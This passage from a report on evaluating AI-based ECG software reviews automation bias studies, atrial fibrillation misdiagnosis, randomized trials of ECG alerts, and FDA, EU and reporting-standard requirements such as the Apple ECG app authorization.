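Experiments with real AI output have found smaller losses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reported an automation bias rate of about 7% among pathology readers. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but readers under pressure followed the AI's errors more closely.

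A clinician who makes the same error as the software might have made it anyway, so a shared error doesn't prove automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched its error in 93 of them, or 77.5%. But in 81 of those 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, and only 12 had changed from right to wrong. In another 20 readings, pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one without adopting an AI error, so some changes are ordinary inconsistency.

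Those 81 readings are still a safety problem because they are shared errors, which the Stanford network and cardiologists may also make.

*Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. Six readers looked for disease of the heart muscle in 403 ECGs, with and without a neural network's help. Of the 2,418 paired decisions, 317 changed from wrong to right with the network's help and 100 changed from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by about nine percentage points overall, and every reader improved. However, 260 of the 403 ECGs came from patients with the disease, a far higher proportion than in an ordinary clinic. Where nearly everyone is healthy, more of the network's errors would be false alarms, and the three-to-one ratio of corrections to new mistakes might not hold.

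Clinicians can also ignore software that is correct. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists working from heart ultrasound measurements misdiagnosed 20.6% of severe cases on their own. The AI identified every severe case, but the cardiologists' reports changed little, and the most experienced cardiologists changed theirs least. A hospital that bought this system because of its perfect score would have gained almost none of the diagnostic accuracy it expected.

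One possible safeguard is to withhold the software's answer when that answer is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Withholding uncertain answers reduced the harm from wrong predictions but increased false negatives and undertreatment, possibly because clinicians took a withheld answer as a sign that nothing was wrong.

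### Wrong readings of atrial fibrillation that reached patients

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, used medical records to trace what happened to patients after a wrong reading, which laboratory experiments cannot show. They reread 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation, and found that the computer was wrong on 442 (19%). *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* is a similar study of primary care in one Swedish region.

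| Patients | Bogun and colleagues | Swedish primary care |
|---|---|---|
| Computer reported AF (or flutter, in Sweden) | 1,085 | 988 |
| Computer was wrong | 382 (35%) | 89 (9%) |
| Doctor did not correct the error | 92 (24% of the errors) | 36 (40% of the errors) |
| Patient received inappropriate drugs | 39 | 12 |

The drugs in the first study included anticoagulants and antiarrhythmics, and those in the Swedish study were anticoagulants. Bogun and colleagues also found that 90 patients had unnecessary tests and that 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent AF based on the computer's mistake. Such a diagnosis can stay in a patient's record for years, since a later normal ECG does not disprove it.

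Doctors caught most of the software's errors in both studies, so the false positive rate alone would greatly overstate the harm. The Swedish software was wrong about a quarter as often as the software in the other study, but the share of patients reported to have AF who received inappropriate drugs was still a third as high (1.2% versus 3.6%), partly because the Swedish doctors corrected a smaller share of the errors. They may have trusted the software more because it was more reliable, or they may have been less used to reading ECGs. In either case, a hospital cannot assume that halving the software's errors will halve the number of patients harmed.

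Both studies began with ECGs that the computer had read as AF, so they don't show what happens to patients whose AF the computer missed. Doctors may be less likely to recheck a tracing marked normal.

Physicians often change the software's reading in routine practice. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* analyzed 159,630 ECGs and found that physicians changed about 30% of the automated readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, and those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. The analysis does not establish which changes were right.

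### A neural network in routine Holter reading

Fiorina, Maupain and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of an Ambulatory ECG Analysis Platform Using Deep Neural Networks*, studied clinicians working with a neural network on 1,000 consecutive 24-hour ECGs from three hospitals in the Paris area. The ECGs were recorded with Holter monitors, which are portable and have several leads. Experienced electrophysiologists had analysed the recordings with a conventional, rule-based program in their normal work. Cardiologists with less than five years' experience then analysed them again with a platform from the company Cardiologs, in which a neural network proposes episodes and the doctor reviews them.

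Both approaches correctly handled 95.6% of cases for the main outcome, detection of a major rhythm abnormality. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.1 to 2.1 percentage points, well within the ten-point margin the researchers had set as acceptable.

| Abnormality | Sensitivity, neural network and junior cardiologists | Sensitivity, conventional program and electrophysiologists |
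|---|---|---|
| AF, flutter or atrial tachycardia | 98% | 91% |
| VT (four beats or more) | 97% | 68% |
| AV block (Mobitz II or complete) | 93% | 57% |
| Pause of at least 2.5 seconds | 95% | 100% |
| Frequent early ventricular beats | 96% | 87% |

Only the differences for AF and VT were statistically significant. The gap for AV block was 36 points but not significant, which suggests that very few patients had it. The electrophysiologists had slightly fewer false alarms for AF, with a specificity of 100% compared with 98%. In the 461 recordings with both times available, median reading time was 4.4 minutes with the network and 6.0 minutes with the conventional program.

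The study is better evidence about the software in use than a score for the network alone, and the less experienced readers had only one day's training on the platform. But it compares those readers using the network with electrophysiologists doing their ordinary work, so it cannot separate the network's contribution from the readers'. The less experienced readers may also have been more careful because they knew they were in a study.

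The reference standard also has the same weakness as the one in the DeepRhythmAI study. An expert settled disagreements between the two analyses, so an arrhythmia that both missed usually counted as absent. Fiorina and colleagues had an electrophysiologist check a random 5% of the recordings on which the analyses agreed, but that reviewer could see both analyses. Three authors were Cardiologs employees, one was a co-founder, and the lead author was a medical expert for the company.

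### Randomized trials of ECG alerts

A randomized trial can directly measure what happens to patients. Researchers randomly assign patients or clinics to care with or without the software, then compare outcomes. Most randomized trials of ECG software have tested alerts for conditions that doctors might otherwise overlook.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) reports the first large trial, EAGLE. The software looked for a low ejection fraction, which means that the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat. The trial randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the software's results or continue as usual. Whole teams were assigned so that clinicians who learned from the results would not also treat control patients. Among 22,641 adults who had an ECG, doctors newly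 diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less within 90 days in 2.1% of those whose teams received the results and 1.6% of the control group.

The gain came mostly from more testing. Among the 6% of patients whom the network flagged, 49.6% had an ultrasound scan in the alert group, compared with 38.1% in the control group. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians received an email suggesting a scan, and further emails if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason. Even with these emails, about half of the flagged patients in the alert group had no scan.

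A similar trial at a Taiwanese hospital randomized 13,631 inpatients whose doctors were not cardiologists (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*). The alert raised the share of patients newly diagnosed within 30 days from 1.1% to 1.5% without increasing the number of scans. Among flagged patients who had a scan, 34.2% had a low ejection fraction in the alert group and 20.2% in the control group. Doctors in the alert group consulted cardiologists more often, which may have helped them choose whom to scan, but the researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the results.

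The researchers also changed the trial's main outcome. The original registration was for 84,000 patients, with an outcome of an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days. The researchers updated it in October 2024, well over a year after the last patients entered the trial. They disclose the change and give clinical reasons for it. But the alert did not significantly increase diagnoses of an ejection fraction of 30% or less, so the original outcome might have produced a weaker result.

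*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial with the most important outcome, death. A neural network estimated each patient's risk of death from an ECG, and the system warned the doctor if the score was above the 95th percentile of a reference population. The trial randomized 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group and 4.3% of the control group had died, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. Topol writes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* that he and his colleagues reviewed 88 earlier randomized trials of medical AI and found none with mortality as its main outcome.

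The confidence interval for the reduction in deaths runs from 1% to 30%, so the true effect could be very small. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% of the alert group died of cardiac causes, compared with 2.4% of the control group, a secondary result that seems too good to take at face value. About a tenth of the patients were high-risk, which would mean roughly two deaths against 19, and a few more or fewer deaths would change the ratio greatly. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but the researchers write that they do not yet know exactly how the alert reduced deaths.

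Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application*, describe three smaller randomized trials, which the table includes.

| Alert for | Patients compared | Main or reported outcome | Without alert | With alert | Relative effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ejection fraction, primary care (EAGLE) | 22,641 | New diagnosis, 90 days | 1.6% | 2.1% | Odds ratio 1.32 (1.01–1.61) |
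| Low ejection fraction, hospital | 13,631 | New diagnosis, 30 days | 1.1% | 1.5% | Hazard ratio 1.50 (1.11–2.03) |
| Low ejection fraction, around childbirth | 1,195 | New diagnosis | 2.0% | 4.1% | Odds ratio 2.12 (1.05–4.27) |
| High risk of death | 15,965 | Death, 90 days | 4.3% | 3.6% | Hazard ratio 0.83 (0.70–0.99) |
| AF, in flagged patients | 520 | New diagnosis, 90 days | 36.0% | 47.8% | Hazard ratio 1.40 (1.03–1.90) |
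| Heart attack (STEMI) | 132 | Median time to reopen the artery | 96 minutes | 82 minutes | 14 minutes less |

### What a trial adds and what it can miss

A trial's result reflects what happens between the software's output and the patient's outcome, which agreement with labels does not measure. Doctors may ignore alerts, waste time on false alarms or abandon correct readings. A trial that counts deaths also does not depend on a panel's reading of the ECGs. In the mortality trial, no cardiologist could have correctly labelled the tracings for "will die within 90 days".

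Counting diagnoses gives a trial a less independent measure, because a patient can be diagnosed only if someone orders the test. EAGLE shows that the alert led doctors to find more cases, but not how many patients with a low ejection fraction went undiagnosed in either group.

Rare harms are hard to detect even in large trials. Suppose an alert leads to an unnecessary catheter procedure that seriously injures one extra patient in every 10,000. A trial group of 8,000 patients would have, on average, less than one such injury. If one occurred and was fatal, a mortality trial would count it, but only as one of about 300 deaths. The same alert, used on ten million patients in a health system, would cause about 1,000 of these injuries.

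The result may also depend on the hospital. Lin and colleagues note in a 2025 review that most prospective studies of ECG networks took place where the networks were developed. Staff there may know the network better and respond to it more readily. EAGLE and the Taiwanese inpatient trial found similar gains, one through more ultrasound scans and the other through better-chosen scans. A hospital with no spare ultrasound appointments or no cardiologist on call might therefore see neither gain.

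A trial tests only one version of the software. Fiorina and colleagues list frequent automatic updates as an advantage of the Cardiologs platform, but acknowledge that a newer version than the one they tested might give different results. An update that improves the average score can still add a kind of error that doctors have not learned to expect.

### When finding more disease does not improve health

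*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* points out that neither EAGLE nor the inpatient trial was designed to show that patients benefited from their diagnoses. Earlier diagnosis of a weak ventricle probably helps, since effective drugs exist. But 30-day mortality in the inpatient trial was about the same in both groups (hazard ratio 1.00, interval 0.84 to 1.17). This result does not rule out a later benefit, because a month is a short time for such drugs to prevent deaths and only a few dozen extra patients received a diagnosis.

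Detecting more AF can mean treating people who have less to gain. In the AF alert trial, the rate of new anticoagulant prescriptions rose from 12.0% to 23.3%. Whether the patients benefited depends on their risk of stroke, which is lower in people whose AF comes in brief, silent episodes than in those with the longer-lasting AF that doctors usually find on an ordinary ECG.

In *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021) randomized 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 with risk factors for stroke, giving a quarter of them a heart monitor under the skin. Doctors found atrial fibrillation in 31.8% of the monitored group and 12.2% of the others, and more than twice as many monitored patients started anticoagulants. Over about five years, 4.5% of the monitored group and 5.6% of the others had a stroke or a clot in another artery.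 This was at best a modest reduction, and it was not statistically significant.

Two trials tested anticoagulants in people whose implanted devices had recorded short episodes of rapid atrial rhythm. *Anticoagulation with Edoxaban in Patients with Atrial High-Rate Episodes* (Kirchhof, Toennis and colleagues, 2023) reported one of them and found that edoxaban did not significantly reduce a combined outcome of cardiovascular death, stroke and other clots. Death or major bleeding occurred in 5.9% of patients a year on edoxaban and 4.5% on placebo.

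*Apixaban for Stroke Prevention in Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation* (Healey, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clearer benefit in 4,012 people whose episodes lasted between six minutes and 24 hours. Apixaban lowered the rate of strokes and other clots to 0.78% a year, from 1.24% on aspirin, but raised the rate of major bleeding during treatment from 0.94% to 1.71%. Treating 1,000 people for a year would therefore mean about five fewer strokes or clots and eight more major bleeds. Many doctors would accept this trade-off for a patient at high risk of stroke, because a stroke often disables permanently and most bleeds do not. For a patient at lower risk, apixaban could do more harm than good.

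These trials required episodes of at least six minutes, whereas Fiorina and colleagues and the DeepRhythmAI researchers counted AF lasting 30 seconds or more. Much of the neural network's advantage over the electrophysiologists in detecting AF came from short episodes that the conventional analysis had missed. Detecting a short episode raises the measured sensitivity as much as detecting a long one, but patients with short episodes include those for whom the benefit of anticoagulants is least certain.

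## What regulators and technical standards require of ECG software

Before a company sells ECG software in the United States or the European Union, a regulator or a government-approved assessor usually reviews how the software performed in tests and where the reference labels came from. They do not require the software to outperform cardiologists, and they largely let the manufacturer choose the reference standard.

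### Sensitivity or percent agreement

In its 2007 statistical guidance on studies of diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises manufacturers to report "sensitivity" and "specificity" only if they compared the new test with a reference standard. FDA defines a reference standard as the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. Researchers usually use the term more broadly, for whatever answer a study scores against. FDA advises manufacturers who compared the test with anything else, such as an older device, to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead.

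Positive percent agreement is calculated the same way as sensitivity, but calling the result sensitivity implies that the reference diagnoses are correct. In the British SAFER readings, the first cardiologist diagnosed AF on 235 ECGs, and the second diagnosed it on 144 of those, a positive percent agreement of 61%. The second cardiologist diagnosed AF on 179 ECGs in total, and the first agreed on 144 of them, or 80%. Nothing in the study justifies treating either cardiologist as the standard for the other.

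The right term for software's agreement with a cardiologist panel depends on whether doctors have a better way to make the diagnosis. Doctors diagnose AF by reading an ECG, so a panel that reads 12-lead recordings is a defensible reference standard, and "sensitivity" is a fair term. Ultrasound is better for diagnosing a thickened ventricle, so a match with a panel of ECG readers is only percent agreement.

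The Stanford study is harder to classify. Its committees diagnosed rhythms in the usual way, but they saw only 30 seconds of a single lead. A 12-lead recording or the surrounding hours of signal might have changed some of their labels. "Percent agreement with a committee of three cardiologists" would describe the result more precisely than "sensitivity".

FDA also lets manufacturers construct a reference standard where none exists. An expert panel can set diagnostic criteria if it works independently of the new test's results and the product's labelling describes the panel's process. The panel's labels can then serve as the reference standard, but using them this way does not make them more likely to be right.

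The guidance, which is not binding, also advises against two practices that can make software look better than it is. One is re-judging only the cases where the new test and the comparison method disagree, much as Hannun and colleagues did with the network's apparent VT errors. The other is discarding recordings on which the test gave no clear answer.

### The technical standards and their databases

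Most of the detailed test procedures come from standards bodies. The American standard ANSI/AAMI EC57 covers software that detects beats, rhythms and changes in the ST segment. IEC 60601-2-47, the international standard for ambulatory ECG systems, combines similar software tests with tests of the recorder. IEC 60601-2-25 covers the electrocardiographs that make standard diagnostic recordings.

| Standard | Labelled recordings it names | Pass marks |
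|---|---|---|
| ANSI/AAMI EC57 | American Heart Association (AHA), MIT-BIH, European ST-T, Creighton University and noise stress databases | None; the manufacturer reports the results |
| IEC 60601-2-47 | The same five | Limits for the hardware, none for the accuracy of rhythm analysis |
| IEC 60601-2-25 | ECGs from the European CSE project and artificial test signals | Limits for measurement errors, none for the accuracy of diagnoses |

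Under EC57, the manufacturer runs the software on the databases and compares the software's beat labels with those in the databases. A beat counts as detected if the software marks it within 150 milliseconds of the reference mark. The comparison excludes the first five minutes of each recording to give the software time to adjust to the patient. The manufacturer then reports sensitivity and positive predictive value, both with all beats pooled and as an average over recordings.

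Pooled sensitivity and average sensitivity per patient can differ a lot. Suppose the software finds 990 of 1,000 early ventricular beats in one patient and five of ten in another. Pooled sensitivity is 98.5%, because the first patient supplies nearly all the beats, but the average across the two patients is 74.5%. A buyer who sees only the pooled figure would not learn that the software missed half of one patient's early ventricular beats.

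These tests make products easier to compare, since everyone uses the same recordings and scoring rules. But developers have had the small MIT-BIH database since 1980 and can tune software to it, deliberately or not, so a high score is weak evidence of how well the software will work on new patients. Under the standards, the databases' labels also count as correct, even where both of the original cardiologists may have missed an error.

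The limits in IEC 60601-2-25 are useful but still allow errors large enough to cause wrong diagnoses. For the PR interval, which is used to diagnose first-degree AV block, the average error may be up to 10 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of up to 10 milliseconds. If a program is at both limits, overestimates on average and has normally distributed errors, it will overestimate the interval by 20 milliseconds or more in about one tracing in six. An error of 20 milliseconds would make a normal interval of 190 milliseconds measure 210, which meets the definition of first-degree AV block.

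IEC has also been preparing a combined standard, IEC 80601-2-86, to replace its separate standards for diagnostic, monitoring and ambulatory ECG equipment.

### The Apple ECG app

FDA authorized Apple's ECG app in 2018 through its De Novo process, a route for devices with no earlier equivalent on the market. The app records a single-lead ECG for 30 seconds while the user holds a finger on the watch's crown, then reports sinus rhythm, AF or an inconclusive result. FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, shows how much the reported accuracy depends on how inconclusive results are handled.

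The main study enrolled 602 people at five sites, about half of them in atrial fibrillation at the time. After five minutes' rest and coaching on posture and grip, each person made simultaneous watch and 12-lead ECG recordings. Three blinded cardiologists independently classified the recordings, and the majority decided when they disagreed.

| App's result | 12-lead: AF | 12-lead: sinus rhythm | 12-lead: other rhythm | 12-lead: unreadable |
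|---|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 236 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Sinus rhythm | 4 | 238 | 4 | 1 |
| Inconclusive: rate or rhythm outside the app's range | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Inconclusive: poor signal | 30 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| No result reported | 13 | 32 | 1 | 0 |

Apple's protocol calculated sensitivity and specificity using only recordings that the app could classify. The goals were 90% for sensitivity and 92% for specificity, and the app easily exceeded both. But 68 of the 556 people with a reported result, about one in eight, got an inconclusive result.

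| Recordings counted | AF reported as AF | Sinus rhythm reported as sinus rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Only those the app classified | 236/240 = 98.3% | 238/239 = 99.6% |
| Inconclusive results added as failures | 236/277 = 85.2% | 238/263 = 90.5% |
| Missing results also added as failures | 236/290 = 81.4% | 238/295 = 80.7% |

If the protocol had counted inconclusive results as failures, the app would have missed both goals. FDA published the figures in the first two rows, so readers can compare them. The bottom row understates the app's performance, because most of the missing results came from problems with the study, such as patients who should not have been enrolled or signals that the researchers could not synchronize. An inconclusive result is also less dangerous than a false "sinus rhythm", because the user knows that the app has not given an answer.

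All three rows leave out AF at heart rates above 120 beats per minute. The app returns an inconclusive result at those rates, and the cardiologists labelled such AF "other rhythm", so the inconclusive result never counts as missed AF. People with untreated AF often have fast heart rates, and they are among those the app is meant to help.

The participants also differed from the intended users. The app is not for people who already have an AF diagnosis, yet most of the AF group had permanent or persistent AF. The AF group's average age was 74, compared with 60 in the other group. Participants were coached and rested, whereas a user at home may be alone and frightened by a racing heart.

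The study population was also enriched for AF, so the app's AF reports would be right less often where AF is rarer. Suppose 1% of the home recordings the app can classify show AF. At the study's sensitivity and specificity, about 70% of its AF reports would be right. If specificity were instead 97.7%, the lower confidence limit, only about 30% would be right.

Cardiologists also read the watch recordings, in an analysis that Apple had not planned in advance. They never confused AF with sinus rhythm in the 494 recordings that they could read and whose 12-lead ECG showed one of the two, while the app confused them in five of 479. The cardiologists found about 7% of recordings unusable, compared with 12% for the app. FDA authorized the app without evidence that it was more accurate than a cardiologist. The app's purpose did not require such evidence, because it gives people a reading when no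 cardiologist is available and its labelling tells them not to act on that reading without consulting a professional.

FDA attached "special controls" to the authorization, which later products of the same kind must also meet:

- A clinical test under the expected conditions of use, reporting sensitivity and either specificity or positive predictive value.
- A test of the algorithm on a dataset that experts have already labelled.
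- Software verification and a hazard analysis.
- A usability test of whether people can use the product from its labelling alone, interpret the result and recognise when to seek care.
- Labelling that summarizes the clinical results and names situations in which the software may perform worse.

For the labelled dataset, Apple used recordings from the AHA and MIT databases, cut into 30-second segments. The FDA redacted the results, so outsiders cannot compare them with those of other products. Apple tested usability with 50 people, 17 of whom had AF.

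The controls contain no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The 90% and 92% goals were specific to Apple's study, and another manufacturer could propose different ones. FDA wrote the new class into federal regulations with *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022).

### The rule for software that flags other heart conditions

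A newer rule, 21 CFR 870.2380, has stricter requirements for test data. It covers software that uses machine learning to estimate whether a patient may have a heart condition and needs further tests. FDA created this class for Viz HCM, which looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that is often inherited. Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, reports that the classification has applied since August 2023 and that the order formally establishing it took effect on 11 September 2026.

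FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* lists the special controls. A manufacturer must test the software on real-world data not used in its development, from at least three geographically diverse sites that supplied no training data. The data must include enough patients from important groups to estimate performance in each, and the manufacturer must report results by site, demographic group and recording equipment. The manufacturer must also justify its performance goals given the risks of follow-up testing.

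The rule is much less specific about the reference standard. Study protocols must describe the "adjudication process(es) for determining ground truth", but the rule does not specify what that process should be. It does not require ultrasound or a catheter measurement, a minimum number of experts, or a measure of how far they agree. A manufacturer could in principle comply with this clause by describing a weak process, though FDA's reviewers could still reject the study.

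FDA accepted a Viz HCM study of 3,196 ECGs, 291 of them from patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. One cardiologist reviewed each patient's chart and any available imaging, and a second checked 60 cases. This review is a better reference standard than reading the ECG alone, but the summary also mentions the Cornell and Sokolow-Lyon criteria, which normally refer to rules for diagnosing a thickened ventricle from the ECG. If the cardiologist applied those rules, the reference standard was not fully independent of the ECG.

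The disease is easy to miss, but patients without imaging counted as healthy if their charts did not mention it. The summary uses an assumed prevalence of 0.2%, and at that rate about six of the 2,905 "healthy" patients might have had the disease undiagnosed. Some of the software's 25 apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

The software found 68.4% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and had a specificity of 99.1%. In the enriched test set, 89% of its alerts were correct. FDA also reports that at a prevalence of 0.2%, only 13.7% of alerts, or about one in seven, would be correct. Sensitivity varied by hospital, from 57.5% to 73.9%, and was 61.2% in women and 75.0% in men.

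All three test hospitals were in eastern Massachusetts, two in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem. FDA accepted them in the same decision that set its requirement for geographically diverse sites, so the standard for "diverse" may be low.

FDA's summary also states that "specificity is sufficiently high to address the risk of false negatives", which is hard to follow because specificity is measured only in patients without the disease. The software missed 92 of the 291 patients who had it. A better argument is that doctors use the software alongside normal care, and its labelling must warn them not to rule out follow-up just because no alert appeared. If doctors heed this warning, a patient whom the software misses is no worse off than without it.

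### EchoNext, Tempus ECG-PH and other 2026 clearances

Once a new class exists, later products can enter it through the 510(k) process, in which FDA decides whether a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA cleared EchoNext this way on 8 June 2026, about four months after receiving the application, according to RegDataLab's *EchoNext by Pathwai, Inc*.

The class covers software that identifies "a single condition". EchoNext, as its developers described it, looks for any of several structural heart diseases, so FDA evidently accepted the group as one condition. Grouping the diseases is workable because an ultrasound scan can show which one a flagged patient has. But a pooled score for the group can hide poor detection of individual diseases, and the rule does not expressly require separate results for each.

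In 2026, FDA also cleared Tempus ECG-PH, which looks for signs of pulmonary hypertension. Doctors can confirm this condition by measuring the pressure in the lung arteries with a catheter. Innolitics' *ECG-AI Cardiac Amyloidosis (CA) 12-Lead Algorithm (1040)* records another clearance under the same rule in April, for software that looks for cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart.

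For all three products, doctors can check the software's answer with tests other than an ECG. The rule expressly excludes software that detects arrhythmias, although Innolitics' *21 CFR 870.2380* lists a category under it for software that predicts AF risk. The requirements for three sites and for results by patient group therefore do not automatically apply to software that reads heart rhythm, whose reference labels are usually the hardest to verify.

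Most rhythm-reading software enters the market through much older device categories. Innolitics' *Cardiology AI* counts 48 products that apply machine learning to ECG signals among 97 cleared cardiology devices. It describes the automated readers as having evolved from decades-old software, with neural networks replacing rules. These readers include a Cardiologs platform for Holter recordings and products from Medicalgorithmics, which makes DeepRhythmAI.

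### What equivalence to an earlier device shows

To clear a device through the 510(k) process, FDA must find that it has the same intended use as a legally marketed device, called the predicate. If the new device's technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through this process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

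Clearance is useful evidence because FDA's reviewers have examined the intended use, the software documentation and the test results, and found no reason to consider the product worse than its predicate. The manufacturer must also report serious incidents and follow quality rules after the product goes on sale.

To get clearance, a company compares its software with another device, not with a cardiologist. It does not have to show that the software outperforms anyone, so EchoNext's clearance does not confirm its developers' finding that it beat 13 cardiologists. Clearance also does not show that patients live longer or have fewer strokes, because the process does not normally require a trial that measures such outcomes.

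Clearance also depends on how well the predicate performed. In a hypothetical line of devices, the first has a sensitivity of 95%, and FDA accepts each successor if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points lower than that of the device before it. After five successors, sensitivity could have fallen to 85% through drops that each seemed small. Reviewers can prevent this by comparing new products with the original device or with a fixed performance goal.

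Chains of predicate devices can become long. *FDA Clears ECG Arrhythmia Analysis Library* (Hodson, 2026) relays a company's statement that 51 later clearances trace their predicates back to ECG software from Monebo Technologies, which has developed such software since 2002. A hospital therefore needs the test results for the product it is buying, because that product's clearance could rest partly on a judgement about software from 20 years ago. A long chain does not show that performance has declined, and later products may be much better.

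A hospital can also learn from a De Novo decision that FDA weighed the probable benefits of a stated use against its probable risks, as it did for the Apple app and Viz HCM. FDA clears a later product in the same class as equivalent to an earlier one, so the clearance relies on that judgement, which may not hold if doctors or patients use the new product differently.

### FDA's draft guidance on AI

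In January 2025, FDA published draft guidance on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which proposed asking manufacturers for more detail about labels. According to FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), manufacturers would have to explain their reference standard, how people annotated the data, and how they kept test data independent of training data. They should not clean the test data, because recordings in hospitals will not be cleaned either. Validation should show both that the device performs to specification and that users can understand it.

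When clinicians supply the reference labels, the draft also recommends describing how the manufacturer collected and combined their answers, and how much those answers varied. If the Viz HCM rule had included this, its readers would know how often the second cardiologist agreed with the first on the 60 shared cases, a figure the published summary does not give.

The guidance was apparently still a draft in late November 2026. FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but its device centre's document log, *CDRH New* (2026), shows no final version up to 25 November. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was again among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. Even the final version would contain recommendations, not binding rules.

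FDA has made more progress on software updates. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan", which sets out the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency published hypothetical examples in October 2026. For ECG software, the value of such a plan depends on its test data, because a manufacturer that retests every version on the same recordings may gradually fit the software to them, raising scores without improving performance on new patients.

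### European device rules and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. It belongs in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent assessor called a notified body reviews the manufacturer's evidence before the product can carry the CE mark required for sale.

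Official EU guidance divides that evidence into three parts. For AF software, the manufacturer would show first that AF is a meaningful finding for the patients concerned, for example because it raises the risk of stroke. Second, it would show that the software reliably produces the correct output from the ECG signal, and third, that this output is clinically useful when the intended users apply it. A high F1 score against a committee's labels mainly supports the second part. The regulation does not prescribe a reference standard or a minimum accuracy for ECG software, so the manufacturer has to justify both. The manufacturer must also keep collecting clinical data after the product goes on sale.

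The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds further duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI-based medical devices that need a notified body's review, and therefore most diagnostic ECG networks. Several of the duties address problems that ECG studies have found:

- Training and test data must be representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". Developers must also have suitable procedures for labelling.
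- The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits and remain aware of automation bias.
- The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the measures behind it.

The demand for error-free data is hard to apply to arrhythmia labels, because when two cardiologists disagree, often nobody can establish who is right. A manufacturer can reasonably keep each reader's original answer, report the disagreement and check a sample against better recordings. Deleting the disputed recordings would make the dataset look cleaner, but it would also make it less representative of the patients the software will be used on.

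These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Under the Act as adopted, they start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028. The following month it proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through the device rules, which would remove many of the Act's direct obligations. In the meantime, the Medical Device Regulation applies to ECG software.

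### STARD-AI and the reporting of studies

Hospitals and researchers often judge ECG software by published papers, which regulators do not control. STARD-AI, a reporting guideline published in Nature Medicine in September 2025, provides a 40-item checklist for studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose disease. It builds on STARD 2015, the general guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, and adds items on datasets, the AI system and possible bias between patient groups.

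The two guidelines cover many of the choices that affect ECG results. Authors should explain why they chose their reference standard, what its assessors knew about the software's answers, how they handled missing and inconclusive results, where the data came from, and how they separated training data from test data. An author who followed these items would have to report the recordings that the Apple app failed to classify along with its 98.3% result.

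STARD-AI is a reporting guideline, so it sets no minimum quality for labels. A study that used a single technician's readings as labels could comply by describing them accurately. But fuller reporting does help readers check a claim of superiority. STARD 2015 already listed confidence intervals around accuracy estimates among the items to report, and Hannun and colleagues did not give them for the F1 scores behind their claim of superiority.

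## Building a safety argument that uses expert agreement

A hospital that buys cleared ECG software must still decide whether the software is safe in its own clinic. A safety argument, which engineers usually call a safety case, records the reasons for that decision. Jia, Verrill and colleagues explain in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025) that British law or regulation requires a safety case in the nuclear, defence and railway industries, and that a clinical safety standard of England's National Health Service (NHS) also requires one.

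Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with a claim about acceptable risk at the top and evidence at the tips. One branch for patch software might look like this:

- **Top claim:** In adults with palpitations, the risk of relying on the software to select what a physician sees is acceptable.
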